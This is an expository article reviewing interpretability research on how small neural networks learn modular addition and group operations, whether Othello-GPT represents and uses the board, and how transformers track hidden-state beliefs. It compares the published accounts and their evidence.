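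Because a ReLU neuron also outputs zero for negative totals, a second neuron computes the same sum with the signs reversed. If both output zero, the card went from place 5 to place 1. There are 25 tests of this kind, one for each pair of starting and finishing places, and together their results identify the shuffle.

Nearly every neuron took only a few distinct input values, one for each coset of some smaller group. So two teams had analyzed the same kind of network on the same task and described different algorithms. Stander and colleagues concluded that even here "it is incredibly difficult to do interpretability research and be confident".

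### What counts as the same algorithm?

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found structure that both teams had missed. In the representation of S₅ that networks most often use apart from the simplest, each shuffle becomes a 4 × 4 matrix. There are five evenly spaced vectors in this four-dimensional space that the matrices only swap around, much as rotating a tetrahedron swaps its corners. A neuron's input from the shuffle x has the form

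bᵀρ(x)a

where b is one of the five vectors and a is a fixed direction. Since the matrices can only turn b into one of five vectors, this number takes at most five values, and the shuffles that give the same vector form a coset. Chughtai and colleagues had noticed the matrices and Stander and colleagues the cosets, but the same weights produce both.

Wu and colleagues also tested their explanation unusually strictly. They wrote a program that uses an explanation and the network's weights to calculate a guaranteed minimum accuracy without trying every input. A wrong explanation can weaken the guarantee but can't make it false. For 45% of their S₅ networks, the program guaranteed at least 95% accuracy and ran three times faster than checking every input. The two earlier explanations alone gave no useful guarantee. Their explanation is clearly better, though more than half of the networks still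 lack such a guarantee.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) started from a training-based prediction that networks would use the Chinese Remainder Theorem when the modulus has factors. For example, 91 is 7 × 13, and the only number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 is 10. A network could work out each remainder separately and take the answer that fits both.

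The prediction was only partly right. The networks preferred frequencies that divide the modulus, but often learned just one of these, alongside others that don't correspond to any exact coset. Neurons for both kinds of frequency behaved alike. McCracken and colleagues therefore broadened the idea to approximate cosets, which are runs of numbers that are close together on the circle for some frequency. Each neuron fires when the answer lies in its approximate coset, and where these sets overlap, the right answer gets the highest score. They argue that Clock and Pizza networks both do this.

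The revised account makes a numerical prediction. Suppose a network picks m frequencies at random for addition mod n. With probability at least r, the right answer will beat every wrong one by more than δm if

m > 2 ln(n/(2 − 2r)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

For n = 113, r = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, this gives six frequencies. The number needed grows only logarithmically with n, and the number that trained networks used also grew logarithmically.

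In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (December 2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues studied the shape formed by the inputs to all first-layer neurons that share a frequency, across all pairs a and b. They proved that the shape is a disc, as in the Pizza algorithm, if each neuron has the same phase for a as for b, and a torus, the surface of a doughnut, if the phases are independent. They downloaded one Clock network and one Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published, and both had the disc. Networks that receive a and b side by side, instead of added together, had the torus. They concluded that the Clock representation, with the sum on the rim of the circle, "does not occur naturally in practice".

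That conclusion is about an intermediate step. It challenges the claim that attention multiplies the inputs before they reach the neurons, but not the evidence about the logits. The Clock network's neurons were most active when a and b were close, yet its logit for the correct answer hardly depended on a − b.

The accounts disagree partly because they use different standards for calling two algorithms the same:

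| Account | What two networks must share | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | The formula for the logits and how it depends on a and b | Clock and Pizza differ |
| Chughtai and colleagues | Multiplying representation matrices and scoring by the trace | All seven groups match |
| Stander and colleagues | Neurons that separate cosets | S₅ and S₆ match, by a different method from the matrix one |
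| Wu and colleagues | A formula for the weights, precise enough to guarantee accuracy | Strong guarantees for 45% of S₅ networks |
| McCracken and colleagues | Neurons that fire on approximate cosets, with several frequencies combined | Clock and Pizza match |
| Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues | The shape formed by the inputs to the first layer of neurons | Clock and Pizza match |

The universality hypothesis fits the evidence better when the learned algorithms are described more abstractly. It could therefore be saved by choosing a description vague enough to cover every network that gets the right answers. McCracken and colleagues avoid this to some extent, because their account would have been wrong if the number of frequencies had grown in proportion to n. They suggest that approximate cosets will explain networks trained on every group, but they tested only modular addition.

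### Deriving the features from training

One way to try to predict these features from the training setup is to consider the margin, the gap between the score of the right answer and that of the highest-scoring wrong answer. Wider margins lower the loss even when the network already gets every training example right. Because weight decay penalizes large weights, training should favor weights that give a wide margin for their size.

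Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, calculated which weights do this best. They assumed one hidden layer, neurons that square their input, and an unusual penalty on the weights in place of ordinary weight decay. The best weights have the form that Chughtai and colleagues had found. In modular addition, these weights use every frequency, which would mean 56 frequencies for p = 113.

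The transformer that Nanda and colleagues analyzed used five frequencies. McCracken and colleagues found that simple one-layer networks do use every frequency, but that adding a learned embedding or another layer sharply reduces the number. They don't know why. The margin argument therefore predicts the right kind of feature but the wrong number of frequencies for the transformer, whose architecture it doesn't cover.

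A theory of the best weights also doesn't show that gradient descent will reach them. For a network with one hidden layer, He and colleagues studied training itself. Their proofs mostly assume neurons that square their input, small initial weights and training on the complete addition table, with no sums held out. They showed that each neuron settles on a single frequency and the phase of its output wave becomes twice the phase of its input waves.

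Some trigonometry shows why this works. Suppose a neuron with phase φ receives cos(wa+φ) + cos(wb+φ). Squaring this gives, among other terms,

2cos(wa+φ)cos(wb+φ) = cos(w(a+b)+2φ) + cos(w(a−b))

The useful term has phase 2φ, so an output wave cos(wc+2φ) lines up with it when c = a + b. If the neurons' phases are spread evenly around the circle, most of the other terms cancel when the network adds up its neurons. But the squares of the individual waves don't cancel completely, and what remains gives the answers 2a and 2b half the score of the right answer. The result, which He and colleagues call a flawed indicator, still ranks the right answer first.

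*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, June 2026) extended this to every finite group, again with squaring neurons and the complete table. From random starting weights, each neuron ends up with one irreducible representation (together with its mirror image, if it has a distinct one). The neuron's weights take the form bᵀρ(x)a, as in the account of Wu and colleagues. But the theorem doesn't require b to belong to a small set of vectors that the matrices swap around, so it doesn't derive the cosets.

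All these derivations came after researchers had seen the features inside trained networks, so the theorists knew what they were trying to derive. Modular addition therefore can't test the derivations independently, though the proofs are no less valid. The June theorem is the best candidate for an independent test because it covers groups that nobody has yet examined in this way. Evidence against it would be a network with squaring neurons that still kept several unrelated representations in each neuron after long training on the full table.

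### A circle where theory predicted 96 dimensions

The theory of neural collapse made a specific prediction in advance, and the prediction was wrong here. Papyan and colleagues described neural collapse in 2020. They found that late in a classifier's training, the network's activations for each class shrink towards a single point, and these points spread out as evenly as possible. Three classes form a triangle, four form a tetrahedron, and K classes form a shape with K − 1 dimensions. Addition mod 97 is a classification task with 97 equally common answers, so the theory predicts a shape with 96 dimensions.

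Tan, Gai and Zhang (2026) point out in *Beyond Neural Collapse* that the networks put the answers on a circle instead, which needs only two dimensions. With 97 points on the circle, neighbors are less than 4° apart, so a circle looks like a poor way to keep classes separate.

They explain it as a trade-off between the loss and the penalty on the weights. The 96-dimensional shape lowers the loss by at most a fixed amount relative to the circle, regardless of the number of classes, K. The circle lowers the weight penalty by an amount proportional to K. Weight decay above roughly 1/K should therefore favor the circle.

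Tan and colleagues also explain how the embedding comes to match the output layer. The gradient that reaches the embedding is always a combination of the output layer's weight vectors. Once those vectors lie in a plane, the gradient can move the embedding only within that plane, and weight decay shrinks any part of the embedding outside it.

These accounts take the plane as an observed fact and don't explain why it appears. Nanda and colleagues' network had five circles, which take up ten dimensions. The trade-off explains well why networks use far fewer than 96 dimensions, but not why they would use exactly two. Neural collapse predicts how a network will separate the answers if it can put them anywhere, but doesn't account for the network having to compute them from a and b.

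### Multiplication in disguise

Networks can also learn multiplication mod p, which for a while seemed to need a different kind of algorithm than addition. In 2024, Furuta and colleagues reported that transformers trained on multiplication used all frequencies, without the few strong ones found in networks trained on addition.

Nguyen (2026), in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, showed that this came from putting the numbers in the wrong order. In multiplication mod 7, for example, the powers of 3, starting with 3⁰, are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, and then they repeat. Every number from 1 to 6 is therefore a power of 3, and its exponent is called its discrete logarithm. Multiplying 2 by 6 means adding their exponents, 2 and 3, to get 3⁵, which is 5 mod 7. This matches the remainder when 12 is divided by 7. Multiplying these numbers mod 7 is therefore the same as adding their discrete logarithms mod 6.

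Nguyen trained a transformer on multiplication mod 113, leaving out zero, with the settings Nanda and colleagues had used for addition. With the numbers in their usual order, the embedding had no strong frequencies, and none of the 512 neurons had more than 85% of its activity at a single frequency. After Nguyen reordered the numbers by discrete logarithm, the embedding had four strong frequencies, and 496 neurons exceeded the 85% threshold. The pattern also appeared for nine other primes, and in about 80% of runs with different random seeds for p = 113. Nguyen's evidence comes from patterns in the weights and activations, without ablations. Doshi and colleagues had already found discrete logarithms in weights for this task in 2024, but hadn't connected them with the puzzle about frequencies.

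The result should have been predictable, because these networks receive numbers as arbitrary symbols and renaming the numbers makes no difference to training. Multiplication mod 113 without zero is therefore the same task for the network as addition mod 112, and a truly different algorithm would have been very surprising. The 2023 account by Chughtai and colleagues, which covers all finite groups, already implied waves in the discrete logarithm. The researchers had examined the network with an unsuitable tool, so a simple argument from the training setup was more reliable than their finding from inside it.

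### Which frequencies will a run pick?

The theories are worst at predicting the details of a particular run. Chughtai and colleagues expected networks trained on S₅ to learn simple representations more often than complex ones. The smallest representations that distinguish all 120 shuffles have four dimensions, so they predicted that networks would learn none larger. Over 50 runs, networks commonly learned five-dimensional ones as well. They also learned one four-dimensional representation more often than another that performs better for the same total weight. Networks did consistently learn the one-dimensional representation first, so simplicity had some influence.

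Chughtai and colleagues suggested that the outcome might be predictable from the starting weights, and later research partly supports this. *Survival of the Fittest Representation* (2024) reports that, in modular addition, frequencies with larger initial signals and gradients were more likely to survive. In their February paper, He and colleagues proved a more precise version for single neurons, showing that the frequency that starts out strongest, with its phases best aligned, outgrows the rest. This is an advance, but it requires measuring the untrained network's weights, so it isn't a prediction from the training setup alone.

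For addition modulo a prime, it is impossible to predict from the task alone which frequencies a network will learn. Multiplying every number by the same nonzero constant turns one frequency into another and leaves the addition table correct. The task therefore favors no frequency over another, so the choice must come from the random starting weights and the random selection of training examples. This is consistent with the June theorem, which implies that in groups where order doesn't matter, a neuron is equally likely to end up with any representation except the trivial one.

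In S₅ the representations really are different, so a theory could in principle give the odds that training selects each one, but none does yet. In *Math for AI Safety* (September 2026), Levine writes that which representations training selects "is still something we discover after the fact", and lists calculating those odds from the network's width and the strength of weight decay as an open problem.

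## Othello: whether a move predictor represents the board

A network must somehow compute sums in modular addition to answer ones it hasn't seen, but it is less clear what it must learn to predict text. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) tested the prediction that training a network to guess the next token (a word or other unit of a sequence) yields only "surface statistics", a long list of correlations that don't reflect the process behind the text. The alternative is a world model, an internal representation of the state of whatever produces the data, which the network uses for its output.

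This is hard to test on ordinary text, because nobody can write down the full state of the world behind a newspaper article. In a board game, the world is the board, and a short program can work out its exact state after every move.

### The argument from form

In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) give the best-known argument that this kind of training is limited. They define a language model as any system trained only to predict strings, and meaning as the relation between a piece of language and what someone intends to communicate with it. Text contains only the language side of that relation, so they conclude that a system trained only on text cannot, in principle, learn meaning, however much text it gets.

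They illustrate this with a thought experiment, which *The Octopus Test for Large Language Model AIs* retells. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and talk by telegraph. A clever octopus taps the undersea cable and learns to predict B's replies. Then it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place, which works well for small talk. But when A is facing an angry bear and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus can't help, because it has never connected the words "bear" and "stick" with actual bears and sticks.

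This argument is narrower than the surface-statistics prediction. Even if the octopus worked out a lot about the structure of the conversations, the conclusion would still follow as long as the octopus couldn't connect the words to bears and sticks. Both claims were made before the Othello experiments, but in general terms that leave open what would count as a surface statistic in a board game.

### Othello-GPT

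Two players play Othello on an 8 × 8 board, which starts with four discs in the center. On each turn, a player places a disc of their own color so that it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. All the trapped discs then flip to the player's color, so a single move can change squares on the far side of the board.

Li and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, such as C5, C4, and the network learned to predict the next one. It never received a board or any rules. The squares were represented by 60 arbitrary symbols, so nothing in the input indicated that C4 is next to B4. Training also did not reward good play, since the moves were random. They trained a second network on about 140,000 championship games.

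Before training, the network's top prediction was an illegal move 93% of the time. Training on random games reduced this to 0.01%, and training on championship games reduced it to about 5%. To test for memorization, Li and colleagues removed every game that opens with C5, one of Black's four possible first moves, and trained a new network on the rest. It made illegal predictions only 0.02% of the time on games it couldn't have seen.

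So the network isn't looking up memorized games. It could still be using surface statistics, since a correlation such as "corner squares are rarely legal early on" also holds in new games. It's hard to see how a list of such correlations could be right 99.99% of the time, but that doesn't show it's impossible.

### Reading the board and editing it

Li and colleagues trained probes to read from the network's activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Always answering "empty" would get about 47% of squares wrong. Linear probes got 20% wrong at the best layer. Nonlinear probes, small networks with one hidden layer, got 1.7% wrong. Nonlinear probes trained on an untrained copy of the network got 26.2% wrong.

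The comparison with an untrained network matters because a nonlinear probe can do some computation of its own. In the extreme case, it could extract the list of moves from the activations and work out the board itself. But a network with random weights also preserves some information about the moves, so a probe that powerful should have done well on it too.

The next step was to find out whether the network uses this information. Li and colleagues chose a square, such as one with a white disc, and repeatedly adjusted the activation x until the probe reported a black disc there:

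x ← x − α ∂L/∂x

L is the probe's error measured against the edited board, and α sets the size of each step. This is gradient descent applied to the activations, while the network's weights stay the same. The researchers had to repeat the edit at each later layer. When they edited only one layer in one example, the next layer restored the original disc, probably because it could still use unedited activations from earlier in the game.

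If the edited board had N legal moves, they took the network's top N predictions and counted as errors any illegal moves among them and any legal moves missing from them. Over 1,000 cases, the network averaged 0.12 errors when they edited its activations and 2.68 when they didn't. On 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, editing reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06.

The result for unreachable boards is the best evidence against the idea that the network relies on surface statistics. Correlations between moves come from legal games, and no legal game leads to these boards. There is no reason to expect a network that relied on such correlations to get the legal moves on them almost exactly right.

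Li and colleagues also edited each square in turn to measure how much it affected a given prediction. In the network trained on random games, the squares that mattered were nearly always the ones that made the move legal. In the network trained on championship games, many other squares mattered too, as we'd expect if strong players consider the whole position.

### Does a linear code lie underneath?

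These results also raised the question of what form the representation takes. Under the linear representation hypothesis, networks represent features as directions in activation space, so researchers can read a feature with a weighted sum of activations and change it by adding a vector. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg trace the hypothesis to 2013 research on word vectors by Mikolov and colleagues in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023).

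The main reason to expect linear features is that a transformer consists largely of matrix multiplications. Every neuron begins by taking a weighted sum of the residual stream, so it can directly use any feature stored as a direction. If a feature were stored in a more complicated way, the network would first need extra computation to extract it. Whether features are linear also matters in practice, because most interpretability tools look for directions.

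Othello-GPT looked like a counterexample to the claim that networks represent features linearly. Linear probes were not much better at recovering the board from the trained network than from the untrained one. But editing the trained network's activations through the nonlinear probe changed its predictions, which suggested that the network used a nonlinear representation of the board.

Two researchers disagreed about whether the board representation was linear before anyone knew the answer. Chris Olah, a pioneer of mechanistic interpretability, predicted that the nonlinear probe was computing on top of an underlying linear representation. Martin Wattenberg, one of Li's coauthors, thought the representation really was nonlinear. Neel Nanda, who had previously worked out the Clock algorithm, reports the disagreement second-hand in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*,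 having heard about it only after finding the answer. Nanda had also leaned towards a linear representation, but considered the editing results moderate evidence against it.

Nanda found the answer by studying a single neuron. It fired on odd-numbered moves when D1 was white and E2 was black, and on even-numbered moves when the colors were reversed. Black normally makes the odd-numbered moves, so in both cases D1 held an opponent's disc and E2 held a disc of the player about to move. These squares lie on a diagonal with C0 (Nanda's numbering starts at zero), so if C0 is empty, the player can legally move there and trap the disc on D1.

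The network plays both sides, so it makes sense for it to represent whether a disc belongs to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). Suppose that it does this with one number per square, +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours". Black opens with C5 and White replies with C4, which flips the disc on D4:

| Square | After C5, White to move | After C4, Black to move |
|---|---|---|
| E4 | white, "mine", +1 | white, "yours", −1 |
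| E5 | black, "yours", −1 | black, "mine", +1 |
| D4 | black, "yours", −1 | white, "yours", −1 |

The disc on E4 stays white, but its number changes sign because the turn has passed to the other player. The disc on D4 keeps the same number because its color changed along with the turn. Over a whole game, white discs get +1 about as often as −1, so the number alone doesn't indicate a disc's color.

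Telling a linear probe whose turn it is doesn't help it distinguish black discs from white ones. Let x be +1 when a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 when it belongs to the opponent, and let t be +1 when Black is about to move and −1 when White is. A disc is black exactly when x and t are equal. The probe needs a sum wx + ct + b that is positive for black discs and negative for white ones. Black discs have (x, t) equal to (1, 1) or (−1, −1), so both w + c + b and −w − c + b must be positive, and adding them gives 2b > 0. White discs have (1, −1) or (−1, 1), which similarly gives 2b < 0. No linear probe can satisfy both conditions. A nonlinear probe can distinguish the colors by computing |x + t|, which is 2 for black discs and 0 for white ones. Nanda suspected that the original probes had learned something like this.

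It also explains the original linear probes' error rates. About 47% of squares hold a disc on average, so a probe that recognizes empty squares perfectly but guesses the color of every disc will get about 23.5% of squares wrong. The probes on the trained networks got 20 to 24% wrong.

Nanda and colleagues found that linear probes reached up to 99.6% accuracy with the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", slightly higher than nonlinear probes using "black" and "white". Editing the board representation also became much simpler, because they could turn "yours" into "mine" by adding a single vector to the residual stream at each layer. This left 0.10 errors on average, about the same as the 0.12 from gradient descent. Adding the "empty" vector erased a disc, with 0.02 errors.

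Olah's prediction was right, and it is one of the clearest successes for a prediction based on training, because it was specific, it followed from the architecture and an informed person expected the opposite. But it didn't specify the labels, which is a general weakness of the hypothesis. If no linear code turns up, its defenders can always say that nobody has tried the right labels yet, as happened with modular multiplication when researchers had the numbers in the wrong order. Nanda and colleagues make a related point with an example from physics. If a network that computes gravity has a neuron that represents the square of a distance, we could call this a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of distance squared, depending on which quantity we think is more natural.

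The rules of Othello give a good independent reason to use the labels "mine" and "yours". If every disc changes color and the turn passes to the other player, the legal moves stay the same. Someone could have predicted the labels from this symmetry, but apparently nobody did before Nanda looked inside the network.

*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu, 2023) found the same linear code in networks with one to eight layers. Even a network with one layer and one attention head predicted legal moves about 95% of the time, and a linear probe could read much of the board from it. But editing this internal board changed the predictions accordingly in a four-layer network and not in one-layer networks, so small networks can contain a readable board without using it. In the eight-layer network, edits worked in the middle layers but not in the last two, even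 though probes were nearly perfect there.

### A program or a bag of rules?

An eight-layer transformer can't work out an Othello position the way most people would, by replaying the game move by move and flipping discs along the way. Each layer can use activations for earlier moves, but only those from earlier layers. If the model finishes computing the board at layer 5, the finished board from the previous move is available only from layer 6 onwards, too late to help with the current one. Nanda and colleagues point out that updating the board move by move would take about as many layers as there are moves, up to 60.

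The network can find the empty squares without any of this, because a square stays occupied once a player has moved there. Attention heads in the first layer copy information about which squares have appeared in the list of moves. After that layer's attention, a probe can tell empty squares from occupied ones with 98.9% accuracy. Other heads attend only to one player's moves, which gives a useful first guess about who owns each disc but is not enough to determine which discs have since flipped.

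In 2024, Lin and colleagues reported that the network seems to handle the rest with a large number of local rules. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes one of their examples, a neuron that fires when the last move was A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4. It pushes the representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". This is often right, because the opponent has just played A4 and may have flipped discs along that line. When it is wrong, later layers have to correct it.

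Lin and colleagues found similar rules for turning the board into legal moves. There are 1,036 patterns that each make a particular move legal, such as an empty square followed by an opponent's disc and then one's own. They found 610 neurons that each detect a small group of these patterns almost perfectly. Neurons in three of the later layers covered 75% of all the patterns this accurately, and about 91% by a looser standard. Removing one of these neurons usually lowered the probability of its move slightly and hardly affected other moves. In the last layer, removing one instead raised the probability of its move by 15% on average. Lin and colleagues suggested that this layer evens out the predictions, since every legal move was equally likely in the training games.

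Other neurons responded mainly to the move number. This could help the network because some squares, such as the corners, are never legal in the first few moves. Lin and colleagues' best guess was that the network had learned a "bag of heuristics", though they couldn't rule out that it also contained a compact algorithm.

Singh and colleagues automated the search for such rules. For each neuron, they trained a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board, to predict how strongly the neuron would fire. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variance for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. The network still predicted legal moves well when the researchers replaced these neurons with their trees, but its performance dropped sharply when they removed the neurons instead.

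They also tested whether each rule correctly describes what its neurons do. For every square, they picked one pattern that makes a move there legal and removed the neurons whose trees matched that pattern. If the trees are right, this should harm the prediction when that pattern makes the move legal, but not when a different one does. Away from the center of the board, the probability of the move fell below a tenth of its original value in 34% of the relevant positions and 8% of the control positions. The neurons therefore do have the role that their rules imply, but in most cases the network could still predict the move without them, so it must have other ways of predicting it that the trees miss.

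Some of these may not be local rules. In the 2025 post *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, Maar describes attention layers as copying each disc's color from the network's activations for earlier moves, but calls this only "a rough approximation". Maar also proposes and then disproves an explanation of how the network computes which discs flip. Maar considers the results mild evidence against individual neurons applying independent rules.

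The phrase "bag of heuristics" makes the network sound less intelligent than it may be. Since it can't replay the game, it has to work on many parts of the board at once, using partial information about the past. Many rules that are usually right, with later layers to correct them, may be close to the best that eight layers can do. Even a simple loop that checks for legal moves would become many separate local checks if someone rewrote it to run in parallel. A network also can't reuse one rule everywhere, as a loop does, so it needs a copy for each part of the board.

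This suggests that whether the rules for different parts of the board are shifted or rotated copies of each other is a better test for a compact algorithm than whether individual neurons look like local rules. If they are copies, a short description generates all of them, and it would be fair to call this an algorithm, which it would not be if each area had its own shortcuts and exceptions. Lin and colleagues' evidence doesn't settle which is true.

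The network seems to take some shortcuts late in the game. Nanda and colleagues compared the layer at which a probe could first read the whole board correctly with the layer at which the network's own predictions were first correct. From about move 30 onwards, the predictions were often correct first, even when the probe only had to get 90% of the board right, or only the squares that made the moves legal. By then, most squares are full and a large share of the empty ones are legal, so simpler cues may be enough. But the network still uses the board at this stage, because editing its representation of the board changed late predictions as expected, with an average of 0.11 errors compared with 1.99 without an edit.

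### Other models and other rules

Most of this evidence comes from one small architecture. But Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of GPT-2, T5, Llama 2 and Mistral. After training on the full set of random games, all seven predicted illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time. When trained on only 20,000 games, models pretrained on ordinary text usually did slightly worse than models trained from scratch.

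Yuan and Søgaard then looked for a linear map that would turn one model's activations into another's. After this alignment, the similarity between pairs of models ranged from 69 to 97%. They regard this as stronger evidence for a world model than probes provide, which seems too generous. The models they compared were trained on only 20,000 games and still made illegal predictions 24 to 38% of the time on random games. Two models can also have similar activations because both represent the move number or the most recent moves. The comparison shows that the models have something in common, but not that they share a representation of the board or use one.

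Yuan and Søgaard also present their results as a counterexample to Bender and Koller. The models learned only from lists of symbols and still gave neighboring squares similar representations, which is hard to reconcile with the view that sequences contain too little information to recover the structure behind them. But Bender and Koller were writing about communicative intent, and a random Othello move doesn't communicate anything. The octopus in their thought experiment could reconstruct every board from the telegraph messages without knowing that people play Othello with discs.

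In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) used interventions to study what happens when one network learns two games at once. In one variant of Othello, only the outermost trapped discs flip. In another, trapped discs disappear and a different rule determines which moves are legal. A third keeps the ordinary rules but scrambles the names of the squares.

When Chawla and colleagues edited the board in one of the games with changed rules, directions from ordinary Othello worked nearly as well as directions from that game itself, which suggests that the network had not learned a separate representation of the board for each game. With the scrambled names, the directions for the two games seemed unrelated, with a similarity of 0.03, until a rotation raised this to 0.98. Random directions reached 0.68 after the same procedure, which is a good reason for caution about similarity scores that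 come from alignment, such as Yuan and Søgaard's.

Sharing a representation causes a problem when the same list of moves leads to different boards under the two sets of rules. In the network trained on ordinary Othello and the variant with fewer flips, Chawla and colleagues found a small circuit that handles these cases. Neurons in layer 4 produce a signal for the squares on which the two boards differ, and an attention head in layer 5 passes on information about which game is more likely. They steered this circuit on lists of moves that fitted both games and measured the probability the network gave to next moves that were legal in only one. Ordinary Othello's share of that probability rose from 48% to 68% when they steered in one direction and fell to 1% when they steered in the other.

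The network handled the variant in which discs disappear differently. Out of 20 million random games of this variant, only about 19 would still be legal in ordinary Othello after ten moves. Representing both boards for the same moves would therefore have helped very little in training, and the network didn't do it well. When a list of moves was legal in both games, probes read the ordinary board with 99% accuracy and the variant's board with 67%. An argument from training would predict this result, though Chawla and colleagues gave the argument together with the result.

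### Does the board help with new tasks?

People often hope that a model which has learned how the world works will apply this knowledge to tasks it wasn't trained on. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests this with an "inductive bias probe", which measures how a network generalizes from a small amount of new data. Despite its name, the probe doesn't read the network's activations.

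For Othello, it works as follows:

1. Assign 0 or 1 at random to each board position.
2. Fine-tune the network on 100 lists of moves, each labeled with the number for the board it leads to.
3. Record the network's answers for other lists of moves.
4. Repeat this with 100 different random assignments and compare the answers.

If the network generalizes by board, two lists of moves that lead to the same board should get the same answer, whatever the order of the moves. Lists that lead to different boards should often get different answers. Vafa and colleagues gave each of these properties a score, where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. Here are the scores for a transformer, with and without earlier training on Othello:

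| | Same answer for the same board | Different answers for different boards |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier training | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Trained to predict moves | 0.70 | 0.62 |

Learning to predict moves didn't improve the score for treating the same board alike, and it lowered the other score. In four other architectures, it raised the first score but also lowered the second.

Vafa and colleagues suggest that the networks group boards by their legal moves. Different boards can have the same legal moves, and a network that only predicts the next move doesn't need to distinguish them. In line with this, the transformer was more likely to give two different boards the same answer if they had the same legal moves. When fine-tuned to output the whole board, the networks often got some squares wrong but still produced a board with the right legal moves.

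They found a more extreme failure in a transformer trained on the orbits of simulated planets. It predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly. But after they fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet, its predictions implied a different, nonsensical law of gravity for each sample of solar systems.

This is compatible with the evidence that Othello-GPT uses a representation of the board. One reason is that the activations also contain other information, such as the order of the moves and which discs have just flipped. With only 100 examples, fine-tuning can use any of this information, and nothing in the original training makes the board the easiest part to use.

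The test is also strange for a network that represents a board square by square. Such a network will tend to treat similar boards alike, which is usually sensible, but the labels are random, so the second score penalizes it for this. Boards with the same legal moves are probably more similar than average, which could account for some of the grouping. The test also covers only 210 openings of ten moves. Vafa and colleagues had a good reason for this limit, since a network could otherwise have done well just by checking whether two lists contained the same moves, but it leaves out most of the game. These objections are weaker against the first score, where a network that relied on the board should have done clearly better than an untrained one.

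Vafa and colleagues got more favorable results on less artificial tasks. They fine-tuned the transformer to predict which color had more discs on the board, and it was right 96% of the time, compared with 75% without earlier training on Othello. In predicting whether Black had more discs in the top or bottom half, it was right 97% of the time, compared with 86%. Learning to predict moves clearly gave the network something useful for questions about the board. It would be wrong to conclude that the network has no world model, or to assume that it will rely on its world model whenever a new task calls for one.

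### Four separate verdicts

Arguments about Othello-GPT often treat "does it have a world model?" as a single question. The evidence supports different answers to four narrower ones:

| Question | What people expected | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Does the network represent the board and use it? | Surface-statistics arguments implied that it wouldn't | Yes, except in the smallest networks |
| Is the representation linear? | Olah said yes and Wattenberg said no | Yes, with the labels "mine" and "yours" |
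| Does it compute the board with a compact algorithm? | No known prediction | Unclear, but it uses many local rules |
| Does it rely on the board in new tasks? | A common hope about models trained on sequences | Only partly |

The surface-statistics prediction failed on the first question, at least for Othello. The local rules refer to who owns which disc, and the list of moves does not record that. This weakens the defence that the rules are themselves surface statistics.

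## Hidden-state tracking: a geometry calculated before it was observed

In Othello, the list of moves determines the board exactly. Most sequences reveal less about the process behind them, so a good predictor has to keep a probability for each state the process could be in. For some simple processes, we can calculate all these sets of probabilities in advance and plot them. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) predicted that the shape of this plot would appear inside a transformer, and then looked for it.

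### Beliefs about a hidden state

A hidden Markov model is a process whose states an observer can't see. At each step it outputs a symbol and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on its current state. One of Shai and colleagues' examples outputs a 0, then a 1, then the result of a coin flip, and starts again. We can call its three hidden states Zero, One and Flip. A typical output is 011010011.

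Suppose an observer knows these rules but starts watching at a random point. The observer's belief is a list of probabilities, one for each state, and it starts at 1/3 each. Then a 1 appears:

| Hidden state | Old belief | Chance of a 1 | Product | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | One |
| One | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 | Flip |
| Flip | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 | Zero |

The products add up to 1/2. Dividing each by this total gives the new belief, which is 2/3 for Flip and 1/3 for Zero. If another 1 appears, the process can't have been in Zero, which always outputs a 0. It must have been in Flip, which always leads to Zero, so the observer is now certain that the process is in Zero.

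This is Bayes' rule, and the general formula is

η′ = ηT⁽ᶻ⁾ / (ηT⁽ᶻ⁾**1**)

where η is the old belief, written as a row of probabilities, and z is the new symbol. The entry in row i and column j of the matrix T⁽ᶻ⁾ is the probability that the process, when in state i, outputs z and moves to state j. Multiplying by **1**, a column of ones, adds up the entries, so the division makes the new belief sum to 1.

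A belief contains more than the odds for the next symbol. Before the observer has seen anything, the next symbol is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the chance that the next two symbols are both 0 is 1/6. After the observer sees a 1 and then a 0, the belief is 1/2 for Zero and 1/2 for One. The next symbol is again equally likely to be 0 or 1, but the next two can't both be 0. A predictor that stored only the odds for the next symbol could not distinguish these two situations and would make worse predictions one step later.

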